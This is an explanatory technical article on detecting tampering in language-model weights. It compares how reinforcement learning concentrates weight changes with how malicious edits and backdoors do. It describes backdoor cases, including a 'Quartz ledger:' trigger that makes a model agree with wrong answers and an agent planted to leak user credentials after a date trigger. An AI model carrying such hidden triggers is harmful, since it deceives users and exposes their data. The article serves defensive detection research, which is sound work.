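# Telling Benign Reinforcement-Learning Updates from Malicious Weight Edits

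## What it means for a model update to be localized

Tampering detection for machine-learning models means checking whether someone has altered a model without permission. Some methods examine only the model's weights. They compare a suspect model with a trusted earlier version, or look for odd patterns in the suspect model alone, and treat a change confined to a small part of the model as a warning sign. But reinforcement learning (RL), a routine stage in training current language models, can also concentrate much of its change in a small part of the model.

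Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether her company may deploy a language model. She has the base checkpoint, which is the trusted saved model the publisher started from, and the updated model, which the publisher says differs from the base only by a round of RL. She subtracts one set of weights from the other and finds that one block of weights deep in the network has changed much more than its neighbours, mostly in a single direction.

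A concentrated weight change can come from either a malicious edit or a benign RL update. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes a way of writing hidden behaviour directly into models that handle images and text. In its test, an AI agent with read-only access to the weights flagged every altered model, relying partly on outliers in a few layers whose neighbours stayed smooth. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-reasoning model, measured a legitimate RL update at 280 places in the network. The largest single change had 89% of its energy (the sum of its squared entries) in one direction.

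### Weights, updates and backdoors

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are in matrices, or rectangular grids, which are grouped into layers that process the text one after another. Activations are the numbers that pass through the layers as the model processes and generates text. They differ with every input, while the weights stay the same. A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to represent one recognizable thing, such as a topic or a request to use a tool.

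A matrix W that receives the activation a returns Wa. The weight difference, ΔW, is the updated matrix minus the base one, so the update shifts the output for the same activation by exactly ΔW·a. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) builds a monitoring method on this identity. ΔW is a complete record of the change to that matrix but a much poorer record of what the model now does, because that also depends on which activations reach the matrix, and those depend on the input.

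Developers can produce a ΔW in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example outputs from an outside source. In RL fine-tuning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some studies also count preference methods such as DPO, which train on pairs of better and worse answers, as RL. Either kind of training can use a LoRA adapter, which is two small matrices whose product is added to the original weights. In a weight edit, someone computes a change and writes it directly into chosen weights without a training run.

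A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima, but if the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the same question, it agrees with Quito. The model's ordinary answers don't reveal the trigger. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by changing the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes both methods.

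### Five senses of "localized"

People who call an update localized may be counting quite different things.

A localized update may be one that changes few individual weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measures this with update sparsity, defined as one minus the fraction of weights that changed. It treats two 16-bit values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, so weights counted as unchanged may have changed slightly, and the percentage can depend on the tolerance. Update sparsity doesn't measure whether the model itself is sparse. A model full of non-zero weights is still full of them after an update that changes only a twentieth of its weights.

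Calling an update localized may mean that it changed few layers or matrices. To check this, the investigator measures the size of each matrix's ΔW, commonly with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the energy), and sees whether a handful of matrices account for most of the total.

A "localized" update may mean a low-rank one. The rank of a matrix of changes is the number of independent directions it contains. Any ΔW splits into a sum of simple pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each piece responds to one direction of input v and writes along one direction of output u with strength σ. The rank is the number of pieces with non-zero strength, and LoRA caps that number in advance. But rank doesn't measure how strong each piece is. A change can have full rank and still carry nearly all its energy in the first piece, because even tiny pieces count towards the rank. The 89% figure for the chess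 model measures strength. That update used LoRA, so its rank was limited from the start, but the cap doesn't force most of the energy into one direction.

An update is localized in a fourth sense if it changes few features. Investigators look for these features in the activations with tools such as the crosscoder, which compares the activations of two or more models by describing them with one shared dictionary of features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) applied a crosscoder to a base model and its SFT and RL descendants, and found far fewer features strongly specific to the RL model than to the SFT model. Unlike a count made on ΔW, such a result depends on which texts the investigators ran through the models.

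Finally, an update may be localized in the sense that only a few parts of the model cause the new behaviour. Testing this requires intervening on a part, either by restoring it to its base value to see whether the behaviour goes away, or by strengthening it to see whether the behaviour grows. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. When they amplified one feature in a model that RL had taught to call external tools, the share of prompts on which the model named a correct tool rose by 65 percentage points. The test used 40 prompts, so the margin of error is wide.

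Of these meanings, the first and third are few weights and low rank, and neither implies the other, as an example with a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can show.

| Change to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix | Entries changed | Update sparsity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 to every entry on the diagonal | 1,000 (0.1%) | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Add the product of one column and one row, neither containing a zero | 1,000,000 (100%) | 0% | 1 |
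| Add 0.01 to a single entry | 1 (0.0001%) | 99.9999% | 1 |

The diagonal change is very sparse, but it has the highest rank the matrix allows because each of its entries acts on a different input direction. The product of a column and a row changes every entry but has rank one. A detector that looks for sparse changes would therefore flag the diagonal change and miss the product, while one that looks for low-rank changes would do the reverse.

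The last row of the table shows that an update can be both sparse and low-rank. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (2009) and *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) both study how to split a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part, and both need extra assumptions because the split may not be unique if the low-rank part is itself sparse.

The other senses of "localized" are just as loosely related to one another. Mukherjee and colleagues found RL updates that left most weights unchanged but reached nearly every matrix, at close to full rank. These updates are localized in the number of weights they change, but not in rank or in which matrices they affect. A LoRA adapter attached to every layer makes low-rank changes without concentrating them in any particular layer. An edit to one matrix is confined to one component but can have any rank.

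An update that is localized in the other senses need not be localized causally, though readers easily assume it is. Khilar gives a good counterexample. His method can often recover a word of the trigger from selected matrices in the early layers, but when he restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In the 32-layer model, no window of four layers was necessary for the behaviour, although the first eight layers together were. So the part of a model where an update is most visible need not be the part that causes the behaviour, and a reviewer who restores only the visible part may not remove the backdoor.

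### Four questions about one change

Suppose our reviewer has established that her ΔW is localized, and in which sense. She still faces four separate questions.

1. How did someone make the change: by RL, by SFT, by a weight edit, or by some mixture?
2. Is it off-baseline, meaning outside the range of change seen in a reference set, a collection of updates known to be legitimate?
3. Does it cause harm?
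4. Did someone with the right to approve it do so?

A publisher's statement that an update came from RL can be true even if the update is malicious, because an RL run can install a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on models that had been poisoned with attackers' data during RL from human feedback, so that they refused harmful requests until a trigger appeared. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that leaks the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. SFT was enough to install this behavior, but they also ran an optional RL stage that rewarded the malicious action when the trigger was present. A weight edit, meanwhile, can have a legitimate purpose. Khilar points to published edits aimed at reducing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user suggests.

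An update's distance from the baseline doesn't establish whether it is harmful. An early form of Khilar's statistic flagged 2 of 6 clean models when their training recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling each update to a common size removed both false positives. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) describes a poisoned model whose weight changes were nearly identical in size, layer by layer, to those of a benign control. That comparison used a coarse measure, and a finer one might separate the two, but a harmful update can still fall within the normal range on whichever measure a reviewer has chosen.

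A model can also have harmful weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which a model picks up from shortcuts in its training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these in much the same way as a planted trigger.

Unlike the other three questions, the fourth cannot be answered by measuring ΔW, because authorization depends on people and permissions. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines tampering as an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its intended behaviour or its data. In the programme that Reese and colleagues report on, the test team trained 19,264 models and deliberately put trojans in roughly half of them so that others could practise detection. Those changes were authorized and useful. If someone copied one of the same files over a model that a company relies on, ΔW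 would be identical, but the act would be sabotage. Under NIST's definition, an engineer who pushes a harmless improvement without approval has also tampered with the system.

### What the reviewer has to work with

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer has a trusted base checkpoint, but many reviewers don't, and without one they can't compute ΔW. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that other structural or behavioural signals may still be informative. The agent in *TrojanMaxxing* had no clean copy to compare with and still raised no false alarms on clean models. Zhong and Raghunathan analysed raw weights instead of weight differences, and their detection ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others. A reviewer who does have a base checkpoint needs the one from immediately before the update under review. If the publisher did SFT and then RL, and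 the reviewer subtracts the model from before both, the difference is the sum of the two updates, and the SFT part may well hide the RL part.

Training data is often missing too. Publishers of open-weight models frequently release the weights but not the data, and Reese and colleagues designed their programme for buyers who can see little or none of it. For an RL update, the data includes the prompts, the scoring rule and the outputs the model produced during training, and most publishers don't keep all of these in one place. Without the data, a reviewer can't search for poisoned examples. Tools that read activations are also much less useful to her because, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out, a feature dictionary built from texts that never contain the trigger will have no feature for the backdoor.

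All fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a change alone is not evidence of a malicious edit. A reviewer who has the training recipe (the algorithm, learning rate, number of steps and so on) can train a benign model the same way and compare it with the suspect. Pallakonda and colleagues sort detection methods by what each one requires. Their weight audit needs both the base checkpoint and the recipe, so model hubs and safety teams can use it but ordinary users cannot. Someone who has only the published weights can still test the model's behaviour, and someone who only runs the agent can inspect each action before it takes effect.

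Judging whether an update is unusual requires comparison models. Khilar scored every word-piece in the vocabulary by how strongly an update acts on it, and found that two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Most of what looks distinctive in a single ΔW is therefore common to any update of that base. The method recovered nothing until he standardized the scores against a handful of clean fine-tunes (five are enough), which made the trigger stand out. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with reference sets available, and much less well on large, complex ones.

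## How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Our reviewer needs to know what ordinary RL does to a model's weights to judge whether a difference is unusual. RL often leaves most weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues compared publicly released models before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights in each had not changed. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The developers allowed every weight to change and added nothing to the training to encourage sparse updates.

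Four of the seven training methods in that comparison are preference methods: DPO, ORPO, KTO and SimPO. Only PPO, GRPO and PRIME are RL in the stricter sense, in which the model learns from its own scored answers. The highest shares of unchanged weights come from the preference methods, with 96.0% for a KTO model and 95.2% for a large DPO model. The four models that used PPO, GRPO or PRIME range from 68.5% to 86.0%. One ORPO model in the paper's appendix falls well below the headline range, at 53%.

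The 86.0% figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO for about 8,000 steps. In a much shorter PRIME run, the unchanged share fell during training, then levelled off at around 80%. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that additional training reduces this share mostly early on, though later measurements on other models make this less certain.

### Few weights, nearly every matrix

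The few weights that change are spread throughout the model rather than concentrated in a handful of layers. In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, almost every matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the activations between other operations and hardly changed.

A larger model gave the same result. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a more efficient way to copy updated weights between machines during RL. Skipping the blocks of weights that hadn't changed would have saved little, because in a 30-billion-parameter model more than 94% of the blocks contained at least one change at every step. That model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each word passes through only a few of its many specialized sub-networks. Even so, 98% of the expert matrices changed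 at every one of ten consecutive steps, so the changes weren't confined to the busiest sub-networks.

The updates were not low-rank either. Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of ΔW in four models and found averages between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. But rank counts directions regardless of their strength, so tiny rounding errors across a stored matrix can by themselves bring almost any update close to full rank. The result rules out exactly low-rank updates, but most of the energy could still lie in a few directions.

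Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run with the same starting model, data and settings, but froze every weight that the original run had left unchanged. Both restricted models scored slightly higher than the originals. The restricted PRIME model solved 72.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 69.8% for the original, and the restricted DPO model averaged 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3%.

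They also argued that the restricted run arrives at nearly the same model as the full run. In the DPO pair 94.0% of the weights matched, in the PRIME pair 90.5% did, and with a looser tolerance of 0.0001 all of them did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both runs leave the frozen weights at their starting values, which makes much of the match automatic. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also only 0.0000005. A weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001, so two runs that change the weights very little will match at that tolerance even if they are changing them in different directions.

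### What counts as an unchanged weight

Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between one storable value and the next grows with the size of the number. The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used therefore suits large weights but not small ones. For example, a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged.

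In their appendix, tightening the tolerance a thousandfold lowered the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8% to 52.5% for a PPO model and from 96.0% to 71.8% for the KTO model at the top of the range. For a GRPO model, the share barely changed, from 68.5% to 68.1%.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged if the old and new values differ by no more than a thousandth of the larger. No two different bfloat16 numbers are that close together, so the test effectively checks whether the stored bits are identical. On this measure, RL left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%. All the RL runs in this count used rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct, so preference methods don't affect the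 range.

Under the better measure, RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does, but not always most of them. The two lowest RL figures, 36% and 38% unchanged, come from long runs on a mixture of tasks, starting from a small 1.5-billion-parameter model. Three other runs from the same starting model, on mathematics or code alone, left between 45% and 54% unchanged. A legitimate RL update can therefore change more than half of a model's weights, and a reviewer who expects 90% sparsity would be wrong to treat such an update as suspicious.

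### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call three gates. The first limits how far a training step can move the model, the second influences where in the weights the step lands, and the third determines which parts of the step remain visible after rounding.

In RL, the model learns from answers it has just produced, so each step makes some of the outputs it already produces more likely and others less. This keeps the new model close to the old one. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every output and grows as those probabilities diverge. Some RL recipes penalize KL divergence directly. Others stop rewarding further change once a word's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction, and Zhu and colleagues show that this also keeps the divergence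 small at each step.

They then turn the limit on outputs into a limit on weights. If one small step produces a KL divergence of at most K, the change to any matrix satisfies approximately

‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the outputs respond when the weights move. Cutting K to a quarter halves the largest possible change. The bound covers a single step, while a full run has hundreds or thousands. It also says little about directions in which μ is close to zero, because weights can move a long way there without much effect on the outputs.

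Other experiments support the idea that RL stays close to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. RL still reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence than SFT, and the model forgot less of what it already knew. SFT seems able to do the same with the right data. In a small image-classification task, they worked out which correct labels would keep the model closest to its starting point, and a model trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than the RL one. Forgetting depends on how close the training data is to the model's existing behaviour, and RL's data is automatically close because the model writes it.

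**Model geometry.** Some directions in a pretrained weight matrix are much stronger than others, and disturbing them tends to change the outputs sharply. A step with a limited KL divergence should therefore mostly avoid them. Zhu and colleagues use a standard result from matrix theory to show that the sine of the angle by which the strongest k directions turn is at most ‖ΔW‖/γ, where γ is the gap in strength between direction k and the next one down. If the change is small relative to the gap, the strongest directions barely rotate.

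The measured models fit this account. RL barely changed the strengths and main directions of the matrices, while SFT shifted both. RL also changed "principal weights", the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the matrix, less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. When RL trained only the principal half of the weights, the model averaged 53.8% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 55.4% when it trained only the other half and 57.4% when it trained all of them. The gap between the two halves is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is only 1.6 points.

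To test whether geometry causes the pattern, they rotated or reordered the internal coordinates of two layers without changing the model's outputs. They then ran RL on the altered model and compared which weights changed with those in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high in the others. This is good evidence that the starting weights influence which weights RL changes, but weaker evidence that geometry is the reason, because rotating a matrix also changes which entries are small, and small entries are the most likely to register a change after rounding.

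**Numerical precision.** Training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in float32 and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Developers commonly publish the rounded version. Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2^(e−7) apart. A rounded weight changes only when its master value has passed the halfway point to a neighbouring value.

A weight near 0.1 lies between 1/16 and 1/8, where neighbouring values are 1/2,048 (about 0.00049) apart. The master value has to move by half of that, about 0.00024, before the stored weight changes. A weight near 0.001 lies between 1/1,024 and 1/512, where the gap is 1/131,072, so a change of about 0.000004 is enough. Adam, the optimizer used in most of this training, typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 in their own runs.

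| Weight near | Gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values | Change needed to move the stored weight | Steps needed, all in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | about 240 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.000004 | about 4 |

The same arithmetic explains why the fixed tolerance distorts the count. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring storable values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Models differ in how many of their changes involve such small weights, which is probably why tightening the tolerance changed the figure greatly for the PPO model but barely for the GRPO model.

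In float32 the gaps are 65,536 times narrower. A step of 0.000001 is far larger than the gap around either weight in the table, so even a single step changes the stored value. A higher learning rate has a similar effect by making each step bigger. At ten times the rate, the weight near 0.1 would need about 24 steps to change instead of 240. Zhu and colleagues found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They and others also report that it vanished when Shenfeld and colleagues trained in float32.

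Hu and colleagues show this most clearly because they examined one GRPO run in several formats. At an average step, over 99% of the float32 master weights changed, but only 0.6% changed after rounding to bfloat16. The same update changed 2.4% of weights in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer gaps, and 0.07% in FP8, a coarse 8-bit format. Our reviewer therefore needs to know which format the publisher trained in and which format the files are in before she interprets a count of changed weights. If someone has converted either checkpoint, the conversion may have added or removed changes unrelated to training.

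### Why the unchanged weights don't change

Mukherjee and colleagues instead attributed the sparsity mainly to training on data close to what the model already produces. When the training examples were the model's own successful answers, even SFT left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO on data unlike the model's outputs left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made little difference, lowering the unchanged share from 69.8% to 68.8%. SFT can therefore produce a sparse update and a preference method can produce a dense one, so sparsity can't identify the training method.

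They also believed that most of the unchanged weights had received no training signal, and classed about 70% of the weights as untouched throughout the PRIME run. Zhu and colleagues dispute this. If the gradients (the signals that determine which way each weight moves) had been zero, a higher learning rate would have made no difference, because any multiple of zero is zero. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured the gradients directly in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They trained five models of up to 7 billion parameters from three model families, with four random seeds. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored weights stayed the same, so the belief that most unchanged weights received no signal now looks wrong.

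The finding about familiar data may still be right, since training on the model's own outputs could keep the changes small, and rounding would then hide the small ones. But the learning rate is another possible explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT because large steps destabilize it, and their runs became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. Mukherjee and colleagues took most of their models from public releases and didn't always know the exact training settings, so some of the gap between RL and SFT may come from the learning rate. Running both methods at the same learning rate, for the same number of steps and in the same format, would show how much.

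Researchers also disagree about how much rounding can explain. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the full explanation, because the float32 master copy accumulates the small updates, and that something must also make RL consistently favour certain weights. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that, given only the sizes of the weights and steps, rounding would hide 95% to 98% of the changes at a single step. They treat rounding and low learning rates as the main cause.

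Both can be right, because sparsity at a single step is different from sparsity over a whole run. At the learning rate that Miahi and Belilovsky used, 0.000003, a weight that moved in one direction for 400 steps would travel 0.0012. That is about five times the distance a weight near 0.1 must move for its rounded value to change. If such a weight is still unchanged at the end, its steps must have been unusually small or must have partly cancelled out. Rounding explains sparsity at each step well, but explaining sparsity over a whole run also requires a reason why the small movements don't accumulate.

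The two 2026 studies extend the observation to more models and training methods. They measure single steps, so their figures of around 99% don't conflict with the much lower ones that Zhu and colleagues found over whole runs.

| Study | Checkpoints compared | Test for an unchanged weight | Unchanged after RL | Unchanged after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Before and after a whole run, preference methods included | Within 0.00001 | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
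| Zhu and colleagues | Before and after a whole run | Same bfloat16 value | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | One step and the next | Same bfloat16 value | About 99% | – |
| Hu and colleagues | One step and the next, 30-billion-parameter model | Same bfloat16 value | 99.3–99.4% | – |

Hu and colleagues also tested models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and found that at least about 98% of the weights were unchanged per step in every model. A reviewer who has only the base checkpoint and the finished model should compare the fraction of unchanged weights she measures with the results of the whole-run studies.

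### Do different runs change the same weights?

Separate training runs change the same weights to some extent. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice on the same model and data with different random seeds. Of the weights that one run changed, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They also compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that used different data and a different seed. The shared weights made up 59.1% of those that one run changed and 33.2% of those that the other changed, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

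Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In one block of layers near the middle of the network, this ratio averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The chance level is high because each run changed so many weights. If two runs each change a random 60% of the weights, then 36% change in both and 84% in at least one, which gives 0.43. The shared changes formed stripes along the rows or columns of each matrix. Models from the Llama and Mistral families showed similar stripes.

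The overlap is greater than chance, but the chance baseline assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. Because of rounding, the same update is more likely to change a small weight than a large one, and runs starting from the same base model share the same small weights. Some of the overlap would therefore appear even if RL updates were spread evenly across the weights. A fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size.

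Many of the same weights also change more than once within a run. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth step, roughly three-quarters of the weights that changed had already changed at an earlier step. Random selection would produce far less repetition, because ten steps at 0.6% each could touch at most 6% of the weights. Much of the repetition may come from small weights that repeatedly cross a rounding boundary.

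This means that the location of an RL update depends partly on the base checkpoint, so the natural comparison for our reviewer is other RL runs from the same base. But she can't tell from this where legitimate changes must fall. Even with the same data and algorithm, about 40% of the weights that changed in one of the DPO runs didn't change in the other, so a change in an unfamiliar place may be ordinary.

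### RL through low-rank adapters

All the whole-run results above come from training that can alter every weight. Many developers instead freeze the original matrix W and train a LoRA adapter, so the updated matrix is W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are the adapter's two small matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If B has one column and A has one row, the update has rank one however long the training lasts.

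Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that such a narrow update didn't limit what RL could teach. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL on two sets of maths problems, trying a range of learning rates for each adapter size. Even rank-one adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within experimental noise. In a larger experiment on harder problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also progressed almost identically with adapters of different ranks and with full training.

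Their explanation is that RL supplies very little information. In SFT, the model learns from every word of an example, but in this kind of RL a whole answer, perhaps thousands of words long, gets a single score. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If each answer yields one bit, the run provides 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for the model has about 3 million trainable numbers. The adapter therefore has room for what the model learns from RL, but the evidence that training will find a good rank-one solution comes from the experiments. With SFT on large datasets, by contrast, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind.

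Zhu and colleagues offer a complementary reason. If useful RL updates avoid a matrix's strongest directions and barely alter its overall structure, a small adapter may be able to approximate them. They tested this with PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest directions. PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

Low-rank adapters don't always match full training exactly. *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reflect on their own attempts, reports that an adapter of rank 128 reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on a maths competition. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full training for RL from human feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Tina* used LoRA for RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and produced reasoning models competitive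 with others built on the same base. The evidence is strongest for maths, where programs can check the answers, but using LoRA for RL is already routine. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a page in the manual for its widely available training library, gives instructions for reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab results.

A legitimate RL update may therefore be low-rank because the developer chose LoRA. Direct weight edits can also have rank one, so rank alone doesn't distinguish the two. The number of matrices changed may be more informative. Thinking Machines Lab got better results from adapters on all the matrices than from adapters on the attention matrices alone, which control how the model combines information from different words. A developer who did the same would leave a low-rank change in nearly every matrix, whereas an edit may change only one, but a developer can also put an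 adapter on a single layer.

RL can concentrate an update further than the adapter requires. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked effective rank, which measures how evenly an update's strength is spread over its available directions. Effective rank fell consistently during RL at every learning rate tested, but grew during SFT in the models that benefited from the training. In controlled comparisons, much of the difference came from a common RL step that subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. A long, ordinary RL run can therefore end with a more concentrated update than a short one.

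If the publisher releases the adapter as a separate file, our reviewer can read its maximum rank from the shapes of B and A. But publishers often merge the adapter into the model and save the result in bfloat16. Rounding then removes the parts of BA that are too small to change a stored weight and slightly distorts the rest. When she subtracts the base checkpoint, she may find that many weights haven't changed and that ΔW has nearly full rank, even though the adapter had rank one. To recover the low-rank pattern, she has to compare the singular values of ΔW, and even that may not be enough if the update was small compared with the gaps between adjacent bfloat16 values.

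## How reinforcement learning can concentrate change in a few features

Our reviewer can learn what the updated model represents differently by running the same texts through it and the base model and comparing their activations. ΔW alone doesn't show this. Three studies from 2026 made this comparison for RL, and each found that the clearest changes involved a small number of features. This is consistent with the finding that RL changes weights in nearly every matrix, since the same update can do both.

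### Comparing two models feature by feature

At each word, a layer's activation is a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in a typical 3-billion-parameter model. A single number in the list rarely represents anything recognizable, because models appear to store far more features than they have numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It calculates how strongly each feature is active, keeps only the strongest (32 out of 12,288, for example), and adds up their directions:

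x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation, z is the strength of a feature, d is its direction and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary until x̂ is close to the original activation.

An investigator can compare two models by passing both sets of activations through one frozen dictionary. Because the dictionary stays the same, any change in a feature's strength must come from the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used this method with SAEs trained on the base model. But a dictionary built for the base model may have no direction for something the update added.

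A crosscoder's shared dictionary avoids this problem. The crosscoder takes in both activations for the same text and calculates a single set of strengths, then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate set of directions. Every feature therefore has two directions, and their lengths show how much it contributes to each model:

r = ‖d_RL‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

A feature with r near 0.5 contributes equally to both models, while one with r near 1 contributes almost entirely to the RL model.

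In an ordinary crosscoder, the investigator calculates r after training and looks for extreme values. In a dedicated-feature crosscoder, she assigns some features to a single model before training. She might reserve 819 features for the RL model and 819 for the base model, and leave the other 6,554 shared. During training, an RL-only feature cannot read or write the base model's activations. Its r is therefore 1 by design, so she examines what the reserved features come to represent.

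### One feature that drives tool calls

Shportko and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained with RL to write tool calls in a fixed format. They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 with reserved features and 12 without, on equal numbers of general web texts and tool-use examples. The crosscoders also differed in dictionary size, how many features could be active at once, and whether training penalized the use of reserved features.

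To find those related to tools, they ranked the features by how much more strongly each responded to tool-use text than to general text. They then steered the RL model by multiplying the contribution of chosen features as it generated an answer. The 65-point gain in tool correctness mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 48 to 82) came from multiplying one RL-only feature at layer 13 by 32. Steering more RL-only features didn't help.

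| Features steered at layer 13 | Number of features | Best gain in tool correctness (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| RL-only | 1 | 65.0 |
| RL-only | 7 | 47.5 |
| Shared | 5 | 47.5 |
| Shared | 38 | 62.5 |
| Unpartitioned crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 |
| Unpartitioned crosscoder | 2 | 57.5 |
| Unpartitioned crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 |

The unpartitioned crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its peak gain of 70 points, but it reached 57.5 points with just two. With only 40 prompts per test, these gains are too close to rank reliably. Reserving features did make the effect easier to find in a single feature, but comparing 1 feature with 33 exaggerates the difference.

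"Tool correctness" is also a weaker measure than its name suggests, because it counts a response as correct if the model named any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not the tool suited the request. In one example, the unsteered model asked the user for more details, while the steered model made up a request to split a list into chunks of two and called a list-splitting tool, which counted as correct. The feature responds mainly to formatting markers, such as the one that opens a tool call, so it seems to push the model towards calling a tool rather than towards choosing the right one.

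The partition creates some of the apparent separation. In a partitioned crosscoder, 98% of an RL-only feature's nearest neighbours were also RL-only. When Shportko and colleagues removed the partition and selected the same number of features, taking those that leaned most towards the RL model, only 16% of a selected feature's nearest neighbours were also in the selected group, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The cluster therefore isn't evidence that RL created a separate region for tool use.

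The reserved features also didn't contain the whole ability. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's tool correctness rose from 0% to an average of 6.8% without any training. It named tools in ordinary prose but never produced the required format, which suggests that the shared features carried some information about which tool to use. Penalizing the reserved features weakened the reconstructed RL model's performance, apparently because the penalty pushed some tool-related signal into the shared features. The researchers conclude that the partition concentrates the most model-specific features but doesn't fully isolate what RL added.

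Reconstruction changed the RL model too, raising its tool correctness from 19% to an average of 50.1% before any steering. The researchers suggest that the crosscoder discards noise and keeps the features that matter for tool calls. Another possibility is that its reconstructions are biased towards tool calls because half of its training text was tool-use examples. In either case, passing activations through the crosscoder alters the behaviour under study, so it isn't a neutral measuring tool.

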